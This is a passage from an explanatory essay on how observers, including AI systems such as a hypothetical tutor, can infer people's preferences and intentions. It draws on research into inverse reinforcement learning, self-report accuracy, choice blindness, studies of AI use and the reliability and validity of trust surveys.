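Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help identify their motive. In one example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. Staying in fits either motive, but someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner could tell which she had. They would still have to know what her thoughts meant, which is hard to establish from brain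 activity.

### Small errors in the model of choice

An observer that needs assumptions still has to choose them, and no simple model of human choice is exactly right. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want (as a reward function) from their behaviour, has standard models that assume people choose the best action or usually come close. A model that doesn't match how people really choose is misspecified. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far a small mismatch can distort the inferred reward function.

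*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a wrong rationality parameter (β) doesn't change how the inferred wants rank different ways of behaving. If the observer thinks people choose less reliably than they do, it infers stronger wants for the same things. This result assumes that the observer works out the values from complete knowledge of the behaviour. β made a large difference in the earlier example of the fork in the path because the observer had fixed the costs in advance and saw only one choice.

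A wrong discount rate is much more serious. Suppose an observer assumes that people value anything tomorrow at 90 percent of what it would be worth today. A step that brings a gain of 90 today and a loss of 100 tomorrow then makes no difference to them:

90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0

The observer could therefore add this step to the wants it attributes to the person without changing the behaviour it predicts. But if the person really values tomorrow at 95 percent, the step is a net loss of 5. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand would leave the prediction unchanged but make the real loss 5,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. A more accurate guess at the discount rate doesn't remove the problem, because larger amounts would produce the same loss.

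Skalse and Abate proved that all the standard models have this weakness, however small the error in the discount rate or in the assumed results of each action. Tiny errors in measuring the behaviour can also matter. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time and the observer records 49.9, the observer infers the wrong preference. Someone so nearly indifferent loses little by getting the wrong drink, but Skalse and Abate's measure of error doesn't include the strength of preferences, so the mistake is scored as a complete reversal.

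These results concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee of accuracy but don't show how often a real observer would go badly wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible wants, but point out that the restriction must not exclude what the person really wants. A designer could, for instance, exclude huge gains and losses that happen to cancel out.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that experiments by Chan and colleagues found large errors when the model of how people choose was wrong, but smaller errors as the model improved. Skalse and Abate also report that being wrong about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

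### The defence of revealed preference

Economists have long had an alternative to theories about mental states, called revealed preference. If someone takes crisps when an apple is available at the same price, they reveal that they prefer crisps. Kleinberg and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938. It requires people to be consistent, so that they don't take the apple the next time they have the same choice. If they are consistent enough, an economist can build a ranking that reproduces their choices and predicts new ones.

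There is a good case for this approach, because people usually have to give something up when they choose, but not when they say they want to eat better. It also protects people from anyone who claims to know what they want better than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that a machine that tried to serve people's preferences, but treated those people as irrational, would have a reason to make decisions for them.

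An economist who treats a ranking as just a summary of choices can accept the proof about crisps and ignore it, because the three explanations don't differ on anything the ranking covers. This view is sound for a shop that wants to forecast its sales. It is less useful for the pantry, which the owner bought to make life better. Anyone who uses a ranking to decide what would be good for a person has to assume that the person understood the options, chose well and would make the same choice again.

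Revealed preference can be hard to apply. The pantry's owner, for example, bought only small bags in the shop but ate everything within reach at home. These choices reveal conflicting preferences, and an observer needs some further reason to decide which one the pantry should follow. Armstrong and Mindermann consider revealed preference an acceptable approximation in many cases, but one that economists can take too far.

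*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) reports a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. The researchers prompted some of them to reconsider which news pages they followed and gave them an easy way to make changes. These users changed their selections a lot, even when they had received no new information about the news outlets. Inertia must have partly explained their earlier selections, so an algorithm that treated those selections as settled preferences would have been partly wrong.

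A defender of revealed preference could reply that the new selection is also a choice, and a better guide to the person's preferences. That seems right, but it implies that some choices are better evidence of preferences than others, and we need a theory of how people choose to tell which ones are.

### Models that include known biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds such a theory into the inference. Its model allows for false beliefs and for temptation. The model represents temptation by dividing the value of a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's degree of impatience.

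With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = 55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / 31 ≈ 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110 / 32 ≈ 3.44, so today they would rather wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

Only some people foresee these changes of mind. In the researchers' example, a person who prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in. A person with similar preferences who knows their weakness takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

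The researchers then gave the model three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The model estimated a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as random error. Fifty people judged the same trips, and 54 percent said the person preferred the café. Given the 7-point margin of error, that is hardly different from an even split, but it is far from what we would expect if people assumed that others prefer whatever they choose most often.

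People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation for a detour. In another experiment, without earlier trips, people and the model both gave more weight to other causes, such as the traveller possibly not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open.

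This approach assumes that the designer has listed the right biases. It also assumes that the café's overall value counts as the person's real preference, and that the pull of fresh doughnuts at the shop door does not. Observing more trips could not establish the second assumption, because it is a judgment about which of the person's wants deserve help. An AI tutor would face a similar judgment with a student who asks for full proofs late on two nights, but on the third starts early and asks the tutor in advance not to give the answer away.

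A person's bias can help an observer infer what they want, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person heads for the one they want more.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

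A designer who can't list people's biases might try to learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but the behaviour also fits someone who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer that had watched the student on other tasks with clear goals could have learned that they tend to underestimate how long work takes.

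The researchers tested this with simulated people moving around small mazes. A neural network first learned how these people planned from 7,000 mazes labelled with what they wanted, then inferred what they wanted in 1,000 others. Another version had no such labels, so it first learned to imitate a rational planner, then adjusted its model of planning and its estimate of what the people wanted together. The simulated people included rational, short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random errors.

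The researchers scored each method by how well acting on the wants it inferred would satisfy the person's true wants. The best possible score is 100 percent.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn planning from known wants | 89.5% |
| Start from rational planning, then adjust | 86.4% |
| Assume the person is rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Assume the person is fully rational | 67.0% |
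| Learn wants and planning together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows the crisps problem in practice. Without any assumption that people are roughly rational, the network inferred wants that were almost useless. Yet for fully rational people it was the best of these methods at predicting behaviour, getting 72 percent of their moves right in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from rational planning. This is what Kleinberg and colleagues warn about, because anyone who judged the methods by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring wants.

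Shah and colleagues were cautious about their own approach because the neural network planned imprecisely. For fully rational people, an exact planner scored 98 percent and the networks about 87, and they concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable. The exact planner averaged only 72 percent across all the simulated people because it did very badly with some who made random errors, which real people often make. Neural networks have also improved a great deal since 2019, so the loss from imprecise planning may now be smaller.

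No real people took part, however, and the method assumes that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. A student may be realistic about how long an essay will take but far too optimistic about proofs. The observer also has to know what the person wanted in the training tasks. A tutor could set a practice quiz and assume that the student wants a high mark, but some students will only want to finish it.

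### Evidence from varied situations

Observing the person in more situations can't by itself separate the three explanations for the crisps, because each explanation fits every situation. It helps once the observer assumes that people roughly pursue what they want. For example, if the price of crisps rises until the person switches to apples, the observer learns how much more they like crisps than apples. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues proved a similar result, that combining observations from several environments narrows down the wants that fit the behaviour.

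Difficult decisions can be especially informative about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which people must trade one kind of mistake against another. A doctor who sees an obvious fracture will treat it, whatever they think about unnecessary treatment. When the scan is borderline, the decision depends on whether the doctor would rather miss a fracture or treat a healthy patient. The paper shows that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that this can work even if the person doesn't always decide in the best way. The analysis still assumes that a stable trade-off lies behind the decisions.

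Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is nearly automatic, while reading it to the end or writing a comment is more deliberate. If people often click on a certain kind of article but seldom finish it, the clicks probably overstate how much they like it. Even a comment may be hasty, though, so estimating what people would choose after careful thought again requires a model as well as the recorded behaviour.

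An imperfect correction for a bias in behaviour can still be useful. People tend to click on the top search results even when better ones are further down. After eye-tracking studies measured this habit, search engineers allowed for it and improved their rankings, although they were still far from knowing everything a searcher had in mind.

A tutor could compare a student's requests at midnight before a deadline with those on a free afternoon. If the student asks for hints when there is time and for full proofs only before a deadline, the requests for proofs probably reflect the deadline more than how the student wants to learn. This assumes that the afternoon requests are a better guide to what the student wants, but a student who has decided that sleep matters more than the course might say that the midnight requests are.

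## What people can report about their own reasons and conduct

A tutor that can't tell from a student's behaviour why they want a proof can ask them. People can report why they did something, what they did and how well it went, but they are not equally reliable on all three. The student might give a reason ("I wanted to see how the induction step works"), describe their conduct ("I tried it myself first") or judge performance ("the solution saved me an hour"). A rough draft would support the claim about trying first. Nobody else can see the student's reason, and the hour saved depends on how long the student would have taken without the tutor.

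### Explaining a choice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a set of experiments on whether people can tell what influenced them. In the best-known one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

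Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, not by looking back at how they made it. A fine weave, for example, seems a better reason to like stockings than their position on a table. If this is right, people who never made the choice should give much the same explanations as people who did.

Nisbett and a colleague used a job application to test whether people know what influences their judgments. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated the applicant, then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had read no application, guessed how such details would influence them. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at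 0.98. For how much participants liked the applicant, the correlation for their reports was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. An accurate report is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger could have guessed the same. Critics later argued that the statistical tests were unsuitable, and that a reanalysis showed participants did have some insight into their own judgments.

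The stocking experiment is weaker evidence against self-report than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people usually know more than an observer about what they are attending to and what they intend. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from knowing how they made it. A student may not know that a large "show solution" button prompted their request but still know that they intend to study the proof, which is mostly what the tutor needs to know.

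### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead, then asked the same question.

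Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 percent of 354 trials, and in at most 26 percent when counting everyone who later said they had noticed something. They were no better at noticing it when the two faces were very different than when they were similar. Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman.

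*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. One clear advantage is that a card trick can show that a particular person's explanation is wrong. The stocking experiment can show an influence only across a whole group, since any one person may have had a good reason to take the pair on the right.

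Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. The effect extends beyond faces. When the same group switched samples that people had tasted or smelled, participants missed at least two thirds of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

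These experiments don't show that people usually invent their reasons. The choices had little consequence, and participants had the wrong photograph in front of them while they talked, so many may simply have described what they saw. But the experiments show how easily a person can justify a choice that someone else attributes to them. If a tutor says, "You wanted the full proof so you could check your own attempt. What made you decide to do that?", a student who had made no attempt might still come up with an answer. The tutor would learn more by asking why the student wanted the proof before offering a guess.

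### When reports are accurate

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, traced many inaccurate reports to researchers' questions. In their model, people can report information that they attended to and still hold in short-term memory. A few seconds of another demanding task can erase it. People then have to search long-term memory, which is less complete, and what they find depends on how the question is worded. If they never attended to the information, they can only infer an answer. People choosing a pair of stockings, for example, probably don't attend to its position.

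The best time to ask people about their thinking is during a task or immediately after it. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who spoke while making a decision produced more material, and more insight into the steps, than people who described the decision afterwards. The best question is about a specific thought on a specific occasion, because "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to give a general theory of how such tasks are done. Practice also makes reports less complete, because people stop attending to steps they have repeated many times.

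Ericsson and Simon also reexamined a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used as evidence. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to fix a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. But according to Ericsson and Simon, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The rest seem to have had the idea all at once, with no intermediate thought to report.

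That explanation of the silence is reasonable, but it fits another of Maier's results less well. He gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. So even the other participants who correctly named the real hint may have been making a plausible guess.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether better interviewing could overcome choice blindness. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, swapping three photographs for each. For two of the swaps, they asked, as usual, why the student had chosen the face. For the third, they put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, picture the faces again and describe what they had looked at and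 in what order, but never asked why they had chosen the face. Students detected 80 percent of the swaps after these interviews and 33 percent without them, although the interviews made them wait much longer to see the photograph again.

The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have given something away, although the researchers checked the transcripts for leading questions about the faces. A larger problem is that Petitmengin and colleagues infer from the students' detection of the swaps that their descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. The interviews repeatedly asked students to recall the two faces, so it is not surprising that they noticed when they were shown the wrong one. Their descriptions may also have been reliable, but someone can remember a face accurately and still be mistaken about what attracted them to it.

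*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people report the reasons for their choices. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one version of the study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between real films, it was 0.57.

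The researchers also applied Nisbett and Wilson's proposed test of whether people know more about their own choices than an outsider does. They showed observers every choice a participant had made and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants were not just inferring their reasons from their own choices. This would have surprised most specialists. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average prediction was 0.44.

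However, the conditions favoured accurate reports, because participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the screen listed every relevant feature. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified which mental shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

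Together, the experiments suggest that people can often say which of the factors they considered mattered to them, but are poor at noticing influences they didn't consider. A tutor is therefore more likely to get a useful answer from "What are you going to do with the proof?" than from "Why do you prefer full solutions?" The student has probably thought about what to do next, but may never have thought about their general preferences.

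### Stated intentions as a standard for observers

Testing how well an observer infers intentions requires a standard for comparison. The maze experiments on inverse planning used other observers' judgments, because there was no real traveller to ask. When there is a real person, the obvious alternative is to ask what they intended.

Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, compared what people meant to do in public Facebook comments with what repliers thought they were doing. They asked 9,174 people whether, in a comment they had written, they had been trying to share a fact, share an opinion, or seek either from others. They also asked 7,129 people who had replied to a comment what they thought its writer was trying to do. Both groups answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely). The average for sharing an opinion was 3.4 among writers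 and 3.8 among repliers, so repliers perceived more opinion-sharing than writers said they intended. Phrases like "in fact" were associated with the writer's intention to share a fact, but had no detectable link with whether repliers saw the comment that way.

The two surveys covered different conversations, because too few people responded for the researchers to match authors with the people who had replied to them. The averages therefore show a general tendency, but not how often individual repliers misunderstood the author they were answering. To study individual misunderstandings, Chang and colleagues used a program trained on the repliers' answers to estimate how each comment would come across. When authors had meant to share a fact, the conversation was more likely to turn uncivil if the comment looked like an opinion. A small check with human annotators found a slight difference in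 the same direction. The misunderstanding may not have caused the incivility, since a sharply worded fact could both look like an opinion and annoy people.

When AI systems learn to predict people's intentions, it matters whose account they are trained on. A program trained on repliers' perceptions was about 3 percent worse at predicting authors' intentions than one trained on the authors' own answers.

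Chang and colleagues treat the commenter's answer as the truth, since only the commenter knows what they intended. That is sensible for a narrow question about one comment, but less safe if the commenter's view has since changed. The survey showed commenters the reply they had received, and someone who has just been contradicted may prefer to remember having stated a fact. Answers hardly varied with the time since the comment, which suggests that forgetting had little effect. This doesn't rule out an effect of the reply, however, because every commenter had seen it.

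A 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe shows how far such memories can shift. High-school students gave their opinions on busing pupils between areas to integrate schools. A week or two later, some of them discussed the subject in a group with a persuasive student secretly working for the researchers, and many changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, students who had favoured busing before the discussion remembered having opposed it. Students who had not joined the discussion remembered their original opinions accurately.

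A stated intention is a much better standard for checking an AI's inference if people give it before they know how things turned out. The question should be about what they are trying to do, not what caused them to do it, and they should have nothing to gain from a particular answer. Researchers testing an AI tutor could ask students what they plan to do with a proof before the tutor sends it, and promise that their answers will not affect the help they get or be shown to their teacher. They could then compare the tutor's guesses with the students' answers.

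Even under these conditions, students' later behaviour is an imperfect check on what they said they would do, since a student who sincerely intends to study the proof may fall asleep instead. Motives are harder to use as a standard than intentions, because wanting to learn sounds better than wanting to be finished, and a student may want to believe that this is their motive as well as say so.

### Describing what one does with AI

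Conduct should be easier to report than reasons, because other people can observe it and computers sometimes record it. But people asked about their usual conduct must summarise many occasions, and their summary may not match records of those occasions.

Anthropic (2025) used Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which its AI model Claude interviews people for 10 to 15 minutes, to ask 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. The company distinguished augmentation, where a person and an AI system work on a task together, from automation, where the system does the task directly. Sixty-five percent of the professionals described the main role of AI in their work as augmentation and 35 percent as automation. Anthropic's records of how a different group of people used Claude showed a more even split, with 47 percent of tasks classed as augmentation, 49 percent as automation, and the rest unclassified.

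Anthropic suggests several possible explanations:

- The people interviewed may differ from the people in the usage records.
- People may edit or adapt Claude's answers after the conversation ends, so the records may make their work look more automated than it is.
- They may use other companies' AI systems for different tasks.
- What people say about how they use AI may differ from what they do.
- They may see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest.

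The first three would leave the professionals' descriptions accurate. Another possibility is that the two pairs of figures measure different things, since the interviews count people and the records count tasks. Suppose that 65 of 100 people use AI mainly for augmentation, in 60 percent of their tasks, and the other 35 use it for augmentation in only 25 percent of theirs. If everyone does the same number of tasks, augmentation makes up about 48 percent of the total:

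0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48

In this invented case, everyone describes their own main use correctly, and the records still show a nearly even split. The gap between 65 and 47 percent therefore does not measure how much people exaggerate.

Some respondents may have had a reason to exaggerate their own part in the work. In the general sample of 1,000, 69 percent mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and "I work on it with AI" sounds better than "AI does it for me". All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60 percent AI and 40 percent their own ideas. People may describe how they would like to work until they are asked about a particular piece of work.

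Comparing each person's answers with their own usage records would remove the differences between samples, but the records would still be incomplete. If a student asked an AI tutor for a proof and left without another message, the log would not show whether the student stopped studying or spent the next half hour working through the proof on paper.

### Judging how much AI helped

To judge how much an AI system helped, people have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial that tested this kind of judgment. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened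 them by 20 percent. But tasks took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

The developers had recorded the times themselves, with screen recordings as a check. They could report how long a task took and still misjudge how AI had affected that time. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI and believes AI cut the time by 20 percent is assuming that the task would otherwise have taken two and a half hours. If AI actually increased the time by 19 percent, the task would have taken about an hour and 41 minutes without it. The developer can't go back and do the same task for the first time without AI, so they have no direct experience that could correct the mistake.

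The study had 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The result also applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add.

In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment, which had begun in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. The experiment had also become harder to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the experiment underestimated its benefit. METR considered the new estimates unreliable for this reason,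 but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

Better tools may have made the developers' optimism more accurate without making them better at judging the tools' effect. A student who says that a full proof taught them more than a hint would have has the same difficulty. Trying another induction problem alone would show what the student understands now, but not what they would have learned from the hint.

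## Post-interaction surveys as measures of attitude

A post-interaction survey asks people to rate an AI system after they have used it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. A rating requires less self-knowledge than an explanation, since a student can report how much they trust an AI tutor without knowing why. But the researcher still has to show that the rating reflects trust rather than politeness, mood or a habit of ticking high numbers.

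### From an attitude to a number

Psychologists call what they want to measure a construct, and they have to define it before writing questions. Scharowski and colleagues use a common definition of trust: the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. A student who can't check a proof, and will lose marks if it is wrong, is in this position.

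The researcher then writes items, which are statements that people with the attitude should rate differently from people without it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a short trust scale with three items:

- "I could trust the AI tool"
- "I was confident in the AI tool"
- "The AI tool was reliable"

People rated each item on a seven-point scale, and the average was their trust score. A student who answered 6, 5 and 4, for example, would get a 5. Averaging several items reduces the effect of a single slip or odd reading of a word. It also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which is convenient but may not be true.

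Many scales include negative items, such as "I am wary of the tutor". On a 7-point scale, the researcher reverse-codes these before averaging by subtracting each answer from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6. This limits the effect of people who agree with everything. If half the items are negative, a student who answers 7 to every item scores 4, the midpoint, instead of 7.

Small changes in wording can change what a survey measures. The three items above are in the past tense, so they cover one session, while an attitude is supposed to last. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), a study of dependence on language models, used eight items about the respondent's main model. One concerns the accuracy of its information, and another whether it will handle personal data "securely and confidentially". A student who trusts the tutor's mathematics but suspects it of reporting to the teacher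 could get the same total score as a student with mild doubts about both.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result. Researchers usually estimate it from a single sitting with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items rise and fall together:

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance is a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. For three items with a variance of 2 each and a total with a variance of 14:

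(3 / 2) × (1 − 6 / 14) ≈ 0.86

An alpha above 0.8 is usually considered good, but alpha rises with the number of items as well as with the correlations between them. If items have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.3, three of them give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. The eight-item scale about accuracy, privacy and other matters had an alpha of 0.88, which requires an average correlation of only about 0.48 if the items have equal variances. The items could therefore measure several partly separate attitudes.

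Alpha is calculated from one sitting, so it also doesn't measure how answers change from day to day. A student in a bad mood may rate every item a point lower, and the answers will still agree with each other.

### Validity

An instrument is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. A high Cronbach's alpha does not establish this, because a researcher could write three statements that all mean "the tutor's answers are long", label their average "trust" and still get an alpha close to 1.

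Real scales have a subtler version of this problem. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being a patient and watch a simulated ultrasound scan. In some versions the technician worked alone, in others they could ask an AI system to check the scan, and in the rest the AI system monitored everything automatically. People then rated three statements: that the technician was trustworthy, that they had a good feeling when relying on the technician, and that they could trust the information the technician presented. Cronbach's alpha for the three items was 0.945 when they were about the technician, 0.958 for the AI system and 0.963 for the two as a team.

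These figures show that the answers moved together, but they would be just as high if all three items measured how much people liked the technician. Kim and colleagues analysed the items separately because they considered the concepts distinct. How AI entered the procedure significantly affected good feeling and trust in the information, but its effect on trustworthiness just missed significance (p = 0.055). This is weak evidence that the items differ, since the three effects were of broadly similar size. It is still a reason to look at each item before averaging them, because an average can't show whether people became more comfortable or more convinced.

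A more extreme case comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), in which a program built on a language model answered a standard questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, each time with a different invented identity. Its answers had an alpha of 0.99, although there was no person whose enjoyment they could measure.

Researchers therefore need other evidence of validity, which they usually divide into several kinds. Scharowski and colleagues tested the most widely used trust questionnaire for most of these. The questionnaire, written more than 20 years ago for automation in general, has seven positive and five negative items. 1,485 Americans each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly. When the chatbot performed badly, it got basic facts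 wrong, such as the colour of the sky.

A scale has criterion validity if its scores agree with some outside standard. Here the standard was how well the AI system had performed, which accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in trust scores. The scale passed, but the test was easy because it involved telling a sound chatbot from an absurd one, and the scale may not detect a smaller difference, such as that between a good tutor and a slightly better one.

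A scale has convergent validity if it correlates with measures of similar things, and divergent validity if it correlates less with measures of different things. Trust scores correlated at 0.85 with a second trust questionnaire and at 0.41 with a measure of positive feelings, which is the expected pattern.

A survey has content validity if its items cover the whole construct. If a researcher's definition of trust includes privacy and honesty, a trust scale with no items about either would lack content validity.

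Construct validity, the broadest kind, includes whether the answers have the structure that the theory implies. The questionnaire's designers believed that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, so a single factor should explain the answers to all 12 items. The single-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.157 on an index of misfit where values below 0.06 are good. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.103, which is still too high, but it met the standard on two other indices. Each group of items had a high alpha (0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust), and Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two scores.

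### How noise weakens a correlation

Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker than they are, because random error in either measure blurs the pattern. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose students' trust in the tutor has a true correlation of 0.6 with how often they accept its answers unchecked. The survey has a reliability of 0.8. The record of behaviour has a reliability of only 0.5, because it covers a few answers on one evening. The researcher will see:

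0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.38

A weak link between ratings and behaviour may therefore be partly noise. With these reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would appear as 0.63.

Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by 0.63, but this also magnifies the uncertainty. With 50 students, an observed correlation of 0.38 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.59, which becomes 0.18 to 0.94 after correction. Correcting for noise would raise an observed correlation of 0.1 to only 0.16, so a researcher who found one that low would have to consider that trust and acceptance may have little to do with each other.

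The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Errors that both measures share can push a correlation up instead.

### Different uses of the same scale

Two students with the same opinion of an AI tutor may rate it 5 and 7 on a 7-point scale because one of them never gives top marks. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind between graders. An AI model and trained people marked written work on the same 20-point scale, and the model's average was 17.3, compared with 11.8 for the people. These marks were for documents, not ratings of an attitude, but survey respondents also have to decide for themselves what deserves a 7.

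Random assignment deals with much of this problem. If students are randomly assigned to versions of a tutor, each group should contain similar numbers of generous and strict raters, so the difference between the groups' averages is still informative. Random assignment doesn't help a researcher who compares countries or treats every score above 5 as "trusting". In those cases, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same described case as well, such as a tutor that gets one answer in ten wrong, and use that rating to adjust the others. This lengthens the survey, and it works only if people understand the case in the same way.

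A tendency to tick high numbers also raises the correlations between scales, because it raises a person's scores on all of them. If this tendency accounts for 30 percent of the variation in each of two scales, and the scales otherwise have nothing in common, they will still correlate at 0.3. Psychologists call this shared-method variance.

A habit of ticking high numbers may explain part of the evidence for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. If they were exact opposites, positive feelings should correlate with them equally strongly in opposite directions. Scharowski and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, and took the difference in strength as support for two attitudes. But correlations of 0.29 and −0.29 would produce the same figures if the habit added 0.12 to both. The correlations for negative feelings, 0.46 with distrust and −0.32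 with trust, are unequal in the same way. These results therefore don't establish that there are two attitudes. Trust and distrust may still be different, since a student can rely on an AI tutor's algebra and be wary of its motives.

The correlation of 0.85 between the two trust questionnaires may also be inflated, because the same people filled in both in quick succession, on seven-point scales. The best remedy is to take one of the measures from another source, such as a usage record, or at least to collect it on another day. If the measures are collected on different days, however, some people drop out and attitudes may change, which makes a low correlation harder to interpret.

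### Timing and before-and-after designs

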